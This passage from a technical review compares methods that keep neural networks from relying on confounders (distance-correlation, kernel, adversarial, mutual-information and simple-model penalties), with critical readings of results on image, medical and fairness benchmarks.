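CIRCE was also slightly better than HSCIC at predicting camera angle from photographs of faces under changing light. Kavak and colleagues repeated the shape and face tasks in the earlier version of their work and found no clear difference between CIRCE, HSCIC and their own method at the best settings. On the shapes, CIRCE responded differently to changes in β than Pogodin and colleagues had reported. Its advantage over HSCIC on these images may therefore depend on details of training.

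Kavak and colleagues added a task with five confounding variables. The network predicted the rotation of a three-dimensional ellipsoid whose position, brightness and size varied with the angle. CIRCE performed poorly, while DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC.

### Conditional distance correlation

DISCO replaces similarities with distances. Distance covariance measures whether cases that are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in another, after centring both tables of distances. It is a form of HSIC with a kernel built from distances. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variables' distance variances gives a distance correlation between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers and vectors, the population value is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

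The conditional version repeats this calculation around each case in the batch. Kavak and colleagues penalise the prediction instead of the hidden features, so let aⱼₖ be the distance between the predictions for cases j and k, and bⱼₖ the distance between their confounder values. Around case i, every case j gets a weight wᵢⱼ that is larger the closer its outcome is to that of case i. The weights add up to one. The local distance covariance is

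Vᵢ = Σⱼₖ wᵢⱼwᵢₖaⱼₖbⱼₖ + (Σⱼₖ wᵢⱼwᵢₖaⱼₖ)(Σⱼₖ wᵢⱼwᵢₖbⱼₖ) − 2 Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(Σₖ wᵢₖaⱼₖ)(Σₖ wᵢₖbⱼₖ)

The penalty turns each Vᵢ into a correlation and averages over i.

The direct calculation builds a separate centred table of n × n distances around each of the n cases, so it stores n³ numbers. For a batch of 1,024 cases, one such block takes 4.3 gigabytes. A version called sDISCO gives exactly the same answer with tables of n² numbers, about 4 megabytes each. Let W, A and B be the tables of weights, prediction distances and confounder distances. The matrix product WA contains the inner sum Σₖ wᵢₖaⱼₖ for every i and j, and WB does the same for the confounder. A third product, of W with the table of aⱼₖbⱼₖ, supplies the first term. Multiplying these tables entry by entry and adding up the rows gives every Vᵢ. The number of multiplications still grows as n³, but graphics processors compute matrix products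 very quickly.

Another version, DISCOₘ, reduces computation by averaging over m randomly chosen cases instead of all n. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, both DISCOₘ and the literal calculation ran out of memory with batches of 1,024 face images. One pass through the training data took 29.1 seconds with sDISCO, 28.3 with CIRCE and 29.4 with Group DRO.

Distance correlation does not change when a variable is multiplied by a constant, so shrinking the predictions does not hide their dependence on the confounder. DISCO has only one bandwidth to set, for the similarity between outcomes, but it affects what the penalty measures. If the bandwidth is very wide, all cases get equal weight and the penalty becomes unconditional. If it is very narrow and the outcome is continuous, nearly all the weight around each case falls on that case itself and the penalty vanishes. At intermediate bandwidths, outcomes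 still vary a little among the weighted cases, so even a perfect predictor can incur some penalty.

### The comparison on six datasets

| Dataset | Outcome | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Quantity that sets a shape's vertical position | Horizontal position |
| Blobs | Intensity of one bright spot | Intensity of a second spot |
| Yale faces | Pose, in three categories | Direction of the light |
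| FairFace | Sex | Light or dark skin |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Land or water background |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words such as "no" and "never" |

Kavak and colleagues report that DISCO consistently outperformed or was competitive with existing methods across these datasets. Their results reflect a correction to an error in the sDISCO code, and they also give the uncorrected figures.

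DISCO clearly outperformed the other methods on dSprites. The images show horizontal position almost exactly but vertical position with much more noise, so an ordinary network relies on horizontal position as a shortcut. On test images without the association, R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain) was 0.417 for ordinary training, 0.467 with an adversary, 0.606 with CIRCE and 0.688 with DISCO.

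Because a program draws the shapes, Kavak and colleagues could also move one shape without changing anything else. They measured how much the prediction changed when a shape moved sideways, and how well the prediction followed changes in the outcome.

| Method | Average change when the shape moves sideways | R² when the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| sDISCO | 0.058 | 0.718 |
| HSCIC | 0.064 | 0.602 |
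| CIRCE | 0.064 | 0.594 |
| Adversary | 0.084 | 0.481 |

The outcome's standard deviation in the test data was 0.2, so some dependence on horizontal position remained with every method. The models trained with the three conditional penalties were almost equally insensitive to horizontal position. They differed more in how much they had learned about the outcome, which accounts for most of DISCO's lead over CIRCE and HSCIC.

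CIRCE did best on Waterbirds, even though Pogodin and colleagues designed it for continuous outcomes. Its regression is easy there because, with only two types of bird, it has to estimate little more than the average background for each type.

On MNLI, adversarial training reached a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, while ordinary training reached 61.6%. This is weak evidence against adversarial estimates of CMI, because the adversary in this comparison did not receive the outcome, so its penalty was unconditional. Negation words are common in contradictions, so removing all information about them harms the prediction. Unstable training may also have contributed to the low accuracy.

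The comparison handicaps IRM in another way, because Kavak and colleagues treated each combination of outcome and confounder as an environment. All cases in an environment therefore have the same outcome, and the best classifier there always predicts that outcome. No single classifier can be best in every environment unless the features predict the outcome perfectly.

The search for good settings favoured DISCO's closest rivals. Kavak and colleagues tried 125 settings for CIRCE and 108 for HSCIC, but 36 each for DISCO and the adversary. They chose among these settings using validation data in which outcome and confounder were not associated, except on MNLI, where they used worst-group accuracy. The results therefore show what each method can achieve when tuned on balanced data. Galstyan and colleagues had ruled out such tuning for their digits. Anyone with balanced data could also use them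 to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, but the baselines did not include this method.

No baseline estimated CMI directly either. Xu's method, which estimates the CMI of the predictions from sample frequencies, would have been a natural baseline on Waterbirds and FairFace, where the outcome and confounder each take two values. The comparison can rank kernel and distance penalties against each other, but it does not test whether either kind is better than penalising information.

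### When one confounder is missing

All these measures require recorded values of the confounder. To study several confounders at once, Kavak and colleagues used another task with drawn shapes, in which a network classifies each shape as large or small and the confounders are its horizontal and vertical positions. They again moved each shape and measured the average change in the predicted probability, separately for each direction. Unlike overall accuracy on a test set, these measurements can show whether a network still uses one position when only the other is recorded.

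A penalty on horizontal position alone may make the network more sensitive to vertical position. Suppose each position indicates the correct size 90% of the time, the two are independent among shapes of the same size, and the image shows size too poorly to help. A network that uses both positions assigns 98.8% probability to the size they both indicate when they agree, and 50% to each size when they conflict, so reversing the vertical cue when they agree changes its prediction by 49 percentage points. If the penalty removes horizontal position, the network relies on vertical position alone, and reversing that cue changes the prediction by 80 points, from 90% to 10%, even though the penalty is zero.

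## Medical images and clinical risk models

Matching patients and controls by age would remove the confounder from the HIV study described in the first section, but it would require discarding 101 of the 223 controls. To train on everyone, Zhao and colleagues built a confounder-free network, CF-Net, whose adversary learns only from people with the same outcome.

### An adversary that sees only healthy people

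CF-Net's encoder turns a brain scan into 4,096 features. In each round of training, the encoder and predictor first learn from a batch drawn from the whole training set. The adversary then learns to predict age from the features of a batch of controls, and the encoder learns to make that prediction harder, also using a batch of controls. Because nobody in these control batches has HIV, the adversary cannot use the age difference between patients and controls.

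Training the adversary this way penalises only the controls' share of the CMI. The patients' share should also fall if age affects healthy and infected brains in the same way, because features that don't reflect those effects in one group won't reflect them in the other. Zhao and colleagues used only the controls because HIV accelerates brain ageing, so the relationship between features and age among patients is partly an effect of the disease, which the network should be free to use.

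The adversary's score is the squared correlation between true and predicted age. Its best prediction is the average age given the features, E[C|Z], so even a perfect adversary scores zero if that average is the same for all feature values. This condition, mean independence, is equivalent to full independence when the confounder takes two values, but it is weaker for age. For example, a feature that separated 45-year-olds from an equal mix of 20- and 70-year-olds would carry a lot of information about age, but the adversary would still score zero because both groups average 45.

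### HIV, puberty and bone age

Zhao and colleagues tested CF-Net on three tasks. The second was to predict sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was a score for pubertal development, which averaged 3.41 in girls and 2.86 in boys. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first two tasks. The matched subsets contain 122 people per group for the HIV task and 200 per group for the sex task, with similar confounder values in both groups.

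| Task | Adversary trained on | Everyone | Matched subset | Younger, or earlier in puberty | Older, or later in puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | No adversary | 71.6% | 68.4% | 59.7% | 75.3% |
| HIV | Controls | 74.1% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 82.4% |
| Sex | No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Sex | Boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Sex | Girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
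| Sex | Boys and girls together | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |

The improvement of 5.8 points on the age-matched HIV subset was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the improvement across all participants was not (p = 0.068). An improvement across all participants is still a little surprising, because age helps to predict HIV in these data and a network that ignores it should lose accuracy. With only 345 people, the penalty may also have reduced overfitting. The results of the sex task fit the theory better. Training the adversary on boys lowered accuracy by 1.5 points across all participants and raised it by 1.2 points on the matched subset.

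Training the adversary on girls made the network worse than having no adversary. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of pubertal development, while few girls had low scores. This suggests that one outcome group cannot always stand in for the other. The experiment did not include the full conditional penalty, which would use both groups but keep them apart, for instance with a separate adversary for each. The adversary trained on both groups together was unconditional and gave the lowest accuracy in every column.

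The third task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays of 12,611 children, with sex as the confounder. Bone age is continuous, so no large group of children shares the same outcome. Zhao and colleagues instead drew a pool of 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with bone ages between 75 and 175 months, sampling equal numbers of each sex within every 10-month interval. In this pool, sex and age are practically independent, so I(Y;C) is close to zero and the chain rule gives

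I(Z;C|Y) ≈ I(Z;C) + I(Y;C|Z)

An adversary that does not receive Y penalises only the first term on the right. If girls' features differed from boys' in one direction at age 8 and in the opposite direction at age 13, the differences could cancel when the ages are pooled and go unpenalised.

The mean error fell from 13.8 months to 11.2, while an adversary trained on all the children brought no improvement. However, the original error probably did not come from a shortcut. Boys in the dataset were 16 months older on average, so a network using sex as a shortcut should overestimate their ages, but the ordinary network overestimated girls' ages relative to boys'. A likelier cause is that girls' bones mature earlier. Correcting for this requires information about sex. An encoder can use that information to interpret the image without passing it on in the features.

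### What goes unchecked among the patients

Nothing in CF-Net's training limits what the features reveal about age among people with HIV. Zhao and colleagues' check after training also used only controls. In that check, a newly trained adversary's age predictions correlated with true age at 0.12, down from 0.95 for the ordinary network. The new adversary had the same architecture as the one used in training, and Gupta and colleagues had found that this kind of check can miss information that the features still contain.

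In the matched subset, CF-Net detected HIV in 76.4% of older patients and 62.7% of younger ones. The gap of 14 points is about half that of the ordinary network, but separation requires no gap. Some of the gap may reflect accelerated ageing, which could make the disease easier to see in older brains. That would justify the choice of controls for finding signs of HIV, but the network would still miss the disease more often in younger patients.

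False alarm rates also differed by age. The published detection rates and balanced accuracies imply rates of about 25% for younger controls and 12% for older ones with CF-Net, compared with 17% and 15% with the ordinary network. If the matched controls divide evenly by age, each rate comes from about 60 people, and CF-Net's 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance could account for much of that gap, but a low correlation between features and age does not replace measuring both error rates at each age.

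### Splitting the features in two

Another group of methods keeps information about the confounder but confines it to a separate part of the representation. In *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*, Fay, Yang and colleagues split the features into two halves, one to predict the outcome and the other to predict the confounder. A MINE critic estimates the mutual information between the halves, and the encoder is trained to reduce it.

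They used 8,326 brain scans from UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO). In one task, the network learned to predict sex from data in which 90% of the women came from UK Biobank and 90% of the men from NAKO. When the test data reversed this pattern, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for an ordinary network and by less than 0.1 for the penalised one. With the penalty, a classifier could identify the cohort from the outcome half 54% of the time, compared with about 63% without it. Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to five datasets, including brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and concluded that the method makes predictions more accurate and reliable.

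This penalty is unconditional, so it conflicts with accurate prediction when outcome and confounder are associated. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, calculated the loss of accuracy in a simple case. A linear model receives noisy readings of two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 and must estimate both, using a separate feature for each. Ordinary regression explains 91.9% of the variance, but only 87.6% once the correlation disappears, because it had used each reading to help estimate the other quantity. Making the two features independent reduces these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. Making them independent given each quantity in turn gives 90.9% with or without the correlation.

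The unconditional penalty can still discourage a shortcut. As in the coin example, if the confounder half captures C, the penalty is lower when the outcome half captures only Y than when it captures both Y and C.

### Comparisons on X-rays and retinal scans

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several such penalties on images of digits and two medical tasks. In the first, a network detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, with sex as the confounder. In the second, it detected drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the confounder was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. Outcome and confounder agreed in 95% of the training images.

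The table gives the AUC on test images where the association is reversed. The "leakage" columns show how often a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the confounder from the features used for diagnosis; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rebalancing means repeating images of the rare combinations until all combinations are equally common.

| Method | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: leakage | X-rays: training time (minutes) | Eye scans: AUC | Eye scans: leakage |
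|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46% | 85% | 6 | 74% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Adversary | 64% | 69% | 19 | 93% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 76% | 14 | 88% | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85% | 54% | 3 | 98% | 55% |
| MINE | 85% | 52% | 52 | 97% | 53% |
| MINE and rebalancing | 84% | 50% | 23 | 97% | 54% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 49% | 82% | 5 | 82% | 88% |
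| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 77% | 60% | 1 | 93% | 96% |

Rebalancing alone did as well as the best penalties on X-rays and took the least time of any method with a comparable AUC. The one-point differences between these methods are well within the variation of 3 to 5 points across training runs. However, rebalancing left much more information about the confounder in the features. As with the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, this matters only if someone will build new predictors on those features.

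The leakage test comes closer to the conditional requirement than the penalties do. Müller and Berens ran it on test images in which outcome and confounder are unrelated. If the features satisfied I(Z;C|Y) = 0, a classifier could predict the confounder in these images no better than chance, so leakage well above 50% means that the features violate the condition. Leakage of 50% does not prove that they satisfy it, because the features and confounder can be associated in opposite directions at the two outcomes, and these associations can cancel.

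Rebalancing made a large difference to distance correlation, probably because it removes the association between outcome and confounder from the training data. The two sets of features can then be independent without any loss of accuracy. Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, apparently because it measures only whether two distributions differ, and Müller and Berens applied it to the two sets of features. Two identical copies of a feature have the same distribution, so they incur almost no penalty even though they are completely dependent. Müller and Berens suggest that the method's sensitivity to the shape of the distributions may explain its results.

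An earlier version of the comparison, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), used a larger network for the same X-ray task and also tested it on data with the same association as in training. The MINE penalty lowered the AUC on those data from 98.5% to 93.8%, but raised it from 45.8% to 87.7% when the association was reversed.

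A penalty's benefit also depends on how strongly the outcome and confounder are associated. On digits, Müller and Berens found no substantial gain until the two agreed more than 85% of the time. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85% agreement.

*MIMM-X* extends the split to several confounders. In its brain-scan experiment, the network classified people as under 51 or over 57, while both sex and cohort matched the age group in 90% of the training scans. On scans with both associations reversed, ordinary training was 27.2% accurate. Penalising only one confounder raised this to 45.7%, still worse than guessing, as expected if the network switched to the other confounder. Penalising both raised it to 82.8%. Rebalancing reached 81.9% and was more accurate than penalising both on scans without any association (87.3% against 82.6%), but it increased the number of training examples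 by 224%.

The result for both confounders also depended heavily on how the training loss weighted the tasks. Without the two weighting schemes that the team added, the same penalty gave an accuracy of 54.0% on the reversed scans and 53.5% on those without an association, barely better than guessing.

### Predicting cardiovascular disease

Clinical risk models often predict an event that has not happened yet, which changes the causal direction. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues, 2018) used the health records of 250,509 Stanford patients, of whom 3,388 later had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. Its adversary was trained to predict a patient's race, gender or age group from the predicted risk and the true outcome. Unlike CF-Net's adversary, it therefore penalised dependence between the prediction and these attributes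 both among patients who had an event and among those who did not, but it acted on the prediction instead of the features.

The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.773. The other columns show how much error rates varied between groups (standard deviation divided by mean), without and with the adversary.

| Attribute | AUC with adversary | Variation in missed events | Variation in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
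| Race | 0.742 | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.451 → 0.563 |
| Gender | 0.743 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.477 → 0.231 |
| Age | 0.694 | 0.347 → 0.043 | 0.927 → 0.522 |

The rates of missed events became much more even, but false alarms varied more by race. These ratios can also be misleading, because a model that misses nearly every event in every group has very even rates of missed events. Some groups were also small. The test set contained a tenth of the patients, so it would include only about 24 Black patients who had an event.

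The loss of AUC was largest for age, as the theory would predict, because age is a genuine risk factor rather than an effect of the disease. Risk rose from 0.6% among patients aged 40 to 55 to 4.0% among those over 75. The penalty encourages the model to give healthy people of all ages the same distribution of scores, which discards useful information. Within single age groups, the AUC fell by at most 0.037, so much of the overall loss came from ranking older patients less reliably above younger ones. Pfohl and colleagues chose the settings that made the score distributions most alike, as long as the AUC on validation data exceeded 0.7. A different selection rule might have reduced accuracy less.

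A 2026 preprint on cardiovascular risk explicitly states the conditional penalty as I(Z;C|Y), in a model that combines heart scans, electrocardiograms, wearable sensors, genetic data and health records. It reports an AUC of 0.994 on UK Biobank data. Its variational estimate of the penalty is the difference of two fitted log-likelihoods, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The preprint also describes this component, "causal alignment", as matching representations across hospitals and types of data. Such matching is a different requirement from the conditional penalty, because a hospital with more heart disease should have different features on average.

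One of its experiments removes causal alignment, and the AUC falls from 0.993 to 0.972. Because there are two descriptions of the component, it is unclear what the experiment removed. The drop is also poor evidence of invariance. If the test patients resemble the training patients, a confounder still helps prediction, so removing a penalty on it should leave the AUC the same or raise it. The component may have improved the model in another way, such as by reducing overfitting.

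The preprint reports nearly equal AUCs for men (0.994) and women (0.993), but these do not establish separation either. Adding the same amount to every man's risk score would leave both AUCs unchanged but give men more false alarms at any fixed threshold.

### What a clinical test would need

A convincing test would start with an ablation that sets β to zero and changes nothing else, with equal effort spent tuning both versions. It would also include rebalancing as a comparison, because rebalancing did so well on X-rays and brain scans.

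Both versions then need a test set in which the confounder has the same distribution for every outcome. The ablation becomes informative on this set because the confounder no longer helps prediction. The set should be large enough to compare detection rates and false alarms at each confounder value. For a detection rate near 70%, reducing the standard error of the difference between two groups to 2 points requires about 1,050 patients with the disease in each group, many times the number in the HIV study. Finding enough patients depends partly on planning. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends collecting data so that confounders vary within every class, then altering possible confounders to see whether the predictions change.

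The third requirement is a hospital that contributed no training data. Resampling one dataset, as Müller and Berens did, changes only the mix of confounder values. A new hospital may also have different scanners, patients and outcome rates, and the penalty's guarantee does not cover all of these changes. Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease on 17,076 scans taken at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019, using an adversary against demographic and technical confounders. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease From Routine Brain Imaging*, which appears to describe the same work, overall accuracy was 90.2% across later scans from that hospital and scans from other hospitals. The method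 also excludes scans that differ too much from the training data, so a fair comparison between hospitals would have to report how many it excluded at each.

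## A penalty without confounder labels: dependence on a simple model

The conditional penalties described so far need a recorded confounder value for every training example. Many datasets have none, and sometimes nobody knows which variable a network should ignore. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use the predictions of a deliberately simple model instead. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data.)

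Vasudeva and colleagues' method depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that are easy to learn even when harder ones predict the outcome better. In several benchmark datasets the confounder is the easier feature. A lake, for instance, is easier to recognise than the shape of a waterbird. They therefore define spurious features as simple features that correlate with the outcome. If the confounder fits that definition, a model too small to learn anything complicated will pick it up by itself.

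### The objective

Training has two stages. The researcher first trains the simple model on the task in the ordinary way. Call its prediction S. The researcher then trains the full network to minimise

average prediction loss + β · I(Ŷ;S|Y)

The simple model's prediction S replaces the confounder C, and the penalty applies to the network's prediction Ŷ instead of its features. For a yes-or-no outcome, Y and a model's prediction together show whether that model was right, so the penalty measures whether the two models' mistakes are related. For example, a simple model that relies on backgrounds misclassifies waterbirds on land, and the penalty discourages the network from failing on the same pictures.

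Once a network has memorised its training labels, it makes no mistakes on the training data, so the penalty is zero whatever the network relies on for other data. The penalty can therefore influence the network only before it memorises the labels. Group DRO has the same limitation.

S is also an imperfect copy of the confounder. In the coin example, where C agrees with Y 90% of the time, a classifier that follows C has a CMI with C of 0.469 bits. If S matches C in 80% of cases, chosen at random, the penalty on this classifier is 0.105 bits. The penalty and the CMI with C still reach zero together, so a larger β can compensate for the smaller penalty.

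Because both predictions take only a few values, the CMI can come from counts. The difficulty is that a count jumps when a predicted probability crosses 50% and is otherwise flat, so it provides no useful gradient. In the version that Vasudeva and colleagues published in 2024, each yes-or-no prediction is replaced in the counts by

1 / (1 + exp(−T(p − 0.5)))

where p is the predicted probability and T = 12.5. This gives 0.998 for p = 1 and 0.78 for p = 0.6. Xu uses a similar differentiable estimate with recorded attributes. A network could lower the estimate by moving its probabilities towards 50% without changing any decisions, although the prediction loss discourages this. On coloured digits, Vasudeva and colleagues also calculated the CMI from ordinary counts, and it fell during penalised training and rose during ordinary training.

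### Choosing the simple model

The simple model should be able to learn the confounder but not the feature that the network ought to use. Vasudeva and colleagues used a linear model when the final network was small and a shallow convolutional network when it was a large image network. On Waterbirds, the shallow network worked better than a linear model, which could not recognise backgrounds, or a ResNet, which also learned to recognise birds.

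They tested the simplicity assumption by training simple models to predict the confounder and the real feature separately. The table gives the models' accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Simple model | Confounder | Real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Linear | Colour: 100% | Digit: 86.6% |
| Waterbirds | Shallow network | Background: 78.4% | Bird type: 60.4% |
| CelebA | Shallow network | Gender: 88.3% | Hair colour: 84.3% |

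The assumption holds clearly for the first two datasets but only weakly for CelebA. When the shallow network was trained on the actual Waterbirds task, it correctly classified 93.3% of the training images but only 54.9% of test images with balanced backgrounds, so it must have relied mostly on the background.

A simple model can also be too accurate. If S equals Y on every training example, the CMI is zero for any network. Vasudeva and colleagues ran into this problem on artificial data where a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, while a second feature separates them with a wider margin but needs several cuts. Their estimate stayed slightly above zero because it uses predicted probabilities, but they needed a starting β of 3,000 to make the network use both features, compared with 0.5 to 75 on real data.

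### What the theory proves

The main theorem concerns linear models with a squared-error loss. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d valid features is normally distributed with standard deviation σ₁ around a mean that depends on the outcome. One spurious feature has standard deviation σ₂ around a mean that depends on an attribute, which agrees with the outcome more than half the time. All the features are independent given the outcome. The simple model is limited to one feature, which is the spurious one if that has the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

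Vasudeva and colleagues then limit the CMI between the two models' outputs to ½ ln(1 + c²) nats. When c is small enough for the limit to matter, the best model's weights satisfy

|weight on each valid feature| / |weight on the spurious feature| = σ₂ / (c · √d · σ₁)

As c approaches zero, so does the spurious feature's weight. With one valid feature, equal noise and c = 0.1, the valid feature's weight is ten times the spurious feature's.

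The proof treats the spurious feature as normally distributed given the outcome. Its actual distribution is a mixture of two normals, because the attribute sometimes disagrees with the outcome. This changes the constant but not the conclusion. The true CMI is at least as large as the formula in the proof, so limiting the true CMI would leave even less weight on the spurious feature.

A second result is that a penalised model can recover the best predictor whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. This holds if the simple model learns only unreliable features, all valid features are complex, and any complex unreliable features remain associated with the simple ones given the outcome. A hidden watermark unrelated to the background would violate the last condition, and the penalty would not discourage the model from using it.

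### Coloured digits with one or two shortcuts

In one experiment, a network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. A harder version added a small patch whose position predicted the label as well as colour did. The table gives accuracy when these shortcuts agree with the label 90% of the time and 10% of the time.

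| Method | Uses environment labels | Colour: 90% | Colour: 10% | Colour and patch: 90% | Colour and patch: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 88.6% | 16.4% | 93.7% | 14.0% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | No | 72.2% | 64.6% | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Simple-model penalty | No | 69.2% | 68.9% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.9% | 93.5% | 13.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 89.2% | 13.6% | 92.3% | 14.1% |
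| BLOOD | Yes | 70.5% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 62.3% |

JTT trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. BLOOD infers groups from the errors of classifiers trained in separate environments. The simple-model penalty made accuracy almost independent of the shortcuts, even when there were two. But accuracy with two was only about ten points above guessing, so the penalty must also have removed much of the information about the digit.

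### Worst-group accuracy and fairness

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the penalty on Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour, MNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a network classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the confounders are mentions of groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Simple-model penalty | Group DRO (with labels) |
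|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6%; 97.3% | 86.7%; 93.3% | 84.3%; 88.6% | 91.4%; 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2%; 95.6% | 81.1%; 88.0% | 75.3%; 84.5% | 88.9%; 92.9% |
| MNLI | 67.9%; 82.4% | 72.6%; 78.6% | 71.5%; 81.4% | 77.7%; 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4%; 92.6% | 69.3%; 91.1% | 74.8%; 84.2% | 69.9%; 88.9% |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but JTT did better on three of them. On CivilComments, the penalty beat even Group DRO, which uses confounder labels. Average accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points on every dataset except MNLI.

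These results still depended on some confounder labels, because Vasudeva and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi (2025) criticises label-free methods in general for relying on such labels, which may not exist. If the labels do exist, last-layer retraining is a strong alternative. Kirichenko and colleagues used it with the same type of network and got higher worst-group accuracy than Vasudeva and colleagues on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

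The penalty also did well on a version of the Adult census data in which 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, while the test data reversed the pattern. Test accuracy was 31.1% with ordinary training, 71.8% with JTT and 78.8% with the penalty. EIIL, which infers environments without labels, also reached 78.8%.

Another fairness test used more than 300,000 online biographies to predict people's occupations. It used a rank correlation to measure how closely the link between predicted occupation and predicted gender followed the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.66 with ordinary training, 0.60 with separate models for each gender and 0.38 with the penalty. The penalty also gave the highest accuracy, 96%. But both the "simple" and the final model were linear, so the result is not evidence for the simplicity assumption.

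On tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital, the penalty raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.9%, about the same as JTT's 78.0%. Both methods' results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs.

### When the simple feature is the valid one

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) constructs a case in which the simplicity assumption is false. Its images of digits carry watermarks that help predict the label in the training environments but may fail to elsewhere. A model must memorise many random patterns to use the watermarks, so the digit's shape, which is the valid feature, is also the simpler one.

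Marty and colleagues model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, measured as the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples. A network should therefore rely on shape until there are enough examples for the watermarks' extra accuracy to save more bits than memorising them takes. Across their experiments, which also included simple shortcuts, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In the watermark case, simplicity bias keeps the network from relying on the watermarks, at least while data are limited.

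The simple-model penalty would work against this protection. Suppose a simple, valid cue is right 90% of the time and a complex confounder is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. The simple model learns the valid cue. A network that follows the same cue has a prediction loss of 0.469 bits and a penalty of 0.469β, while one that follows the confounder has a loss of 0.722 bits and no penalty. Once β exceeds 0.54, the confounder gives the lower total, although ordinary training would have selected the valid cue. If the confounder later matches the outcome only 20% of the time, the network that follows it will be 20% accurate, compared with 90% for one that follows the valid cue.

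CelebA lies between the two extremes. Vasudeva and colleagues describe their method as not very effective there because gender and hair colour are about equally simple, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 28 points. The 11-point drop in average accuracy may be a better sign of the problem, since the penalty also discourages the use of valid information when the simple model has learned something about hair colour.

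Whether a network learns the confounder first also depends on more than complexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a valid feature of strength u and a spurious feature of strength v that agrees with the outcome with probability α. The model favours the spurious feature when

v(2α − 1) > u

At 90% agreement, the spurious signal must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the valid one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found a similar threshold with digits and a spurious pixel. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent helped when the pixel was faint and hurt when it was bright. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on such assumptions may do poorly because spurious correlations in real data are complex and hard to identify.

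### Adding noise to the labels

Seo and colleagues tested label noise alongside their labelled penalty. Label noise needs neither confounder labels nor a simple model. The table shows how their results for CelebA hair colour varied with the share of training labels replaced with wrong ones. Cobias is their estimate of the CMI between the features and gender.

| Labels replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
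|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 53.2% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 60.6% |
| Cobias | 0.435 | 0.362 | 0.286 | 0.209 |

Worst-group accuracy was highest with 20% noise, although Cobias kept falling beyond that.

Seo and colleagues claim that noise weakens spurious correlations more than genuine ones, and support this with the ratio I(C;Ỹ)/I(Y;Ỹ), where Ỹ is the noisy label. For gender and hair colour, the ratio is 0.187 without noise and falls as noise increases. But in the coin example, it rises from 0.53 to 0.62 with 20% noise. It also rises, from 0.18 to 0.22, for the CelebA training counts if both hair colours are equally common, as they are after Seo and colleagues' resampling.

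The noise also does not change which decisions are best. If a person is blond with probability p, the noisy label is "blond" with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which exceeds 50% exactly when p does. With unlimited data, an ideal classifier would therefore rely on the confounder as much as before. The benefit must come from how networks learn from limited data, perhaps because they cannot memorise labels that keep changing.

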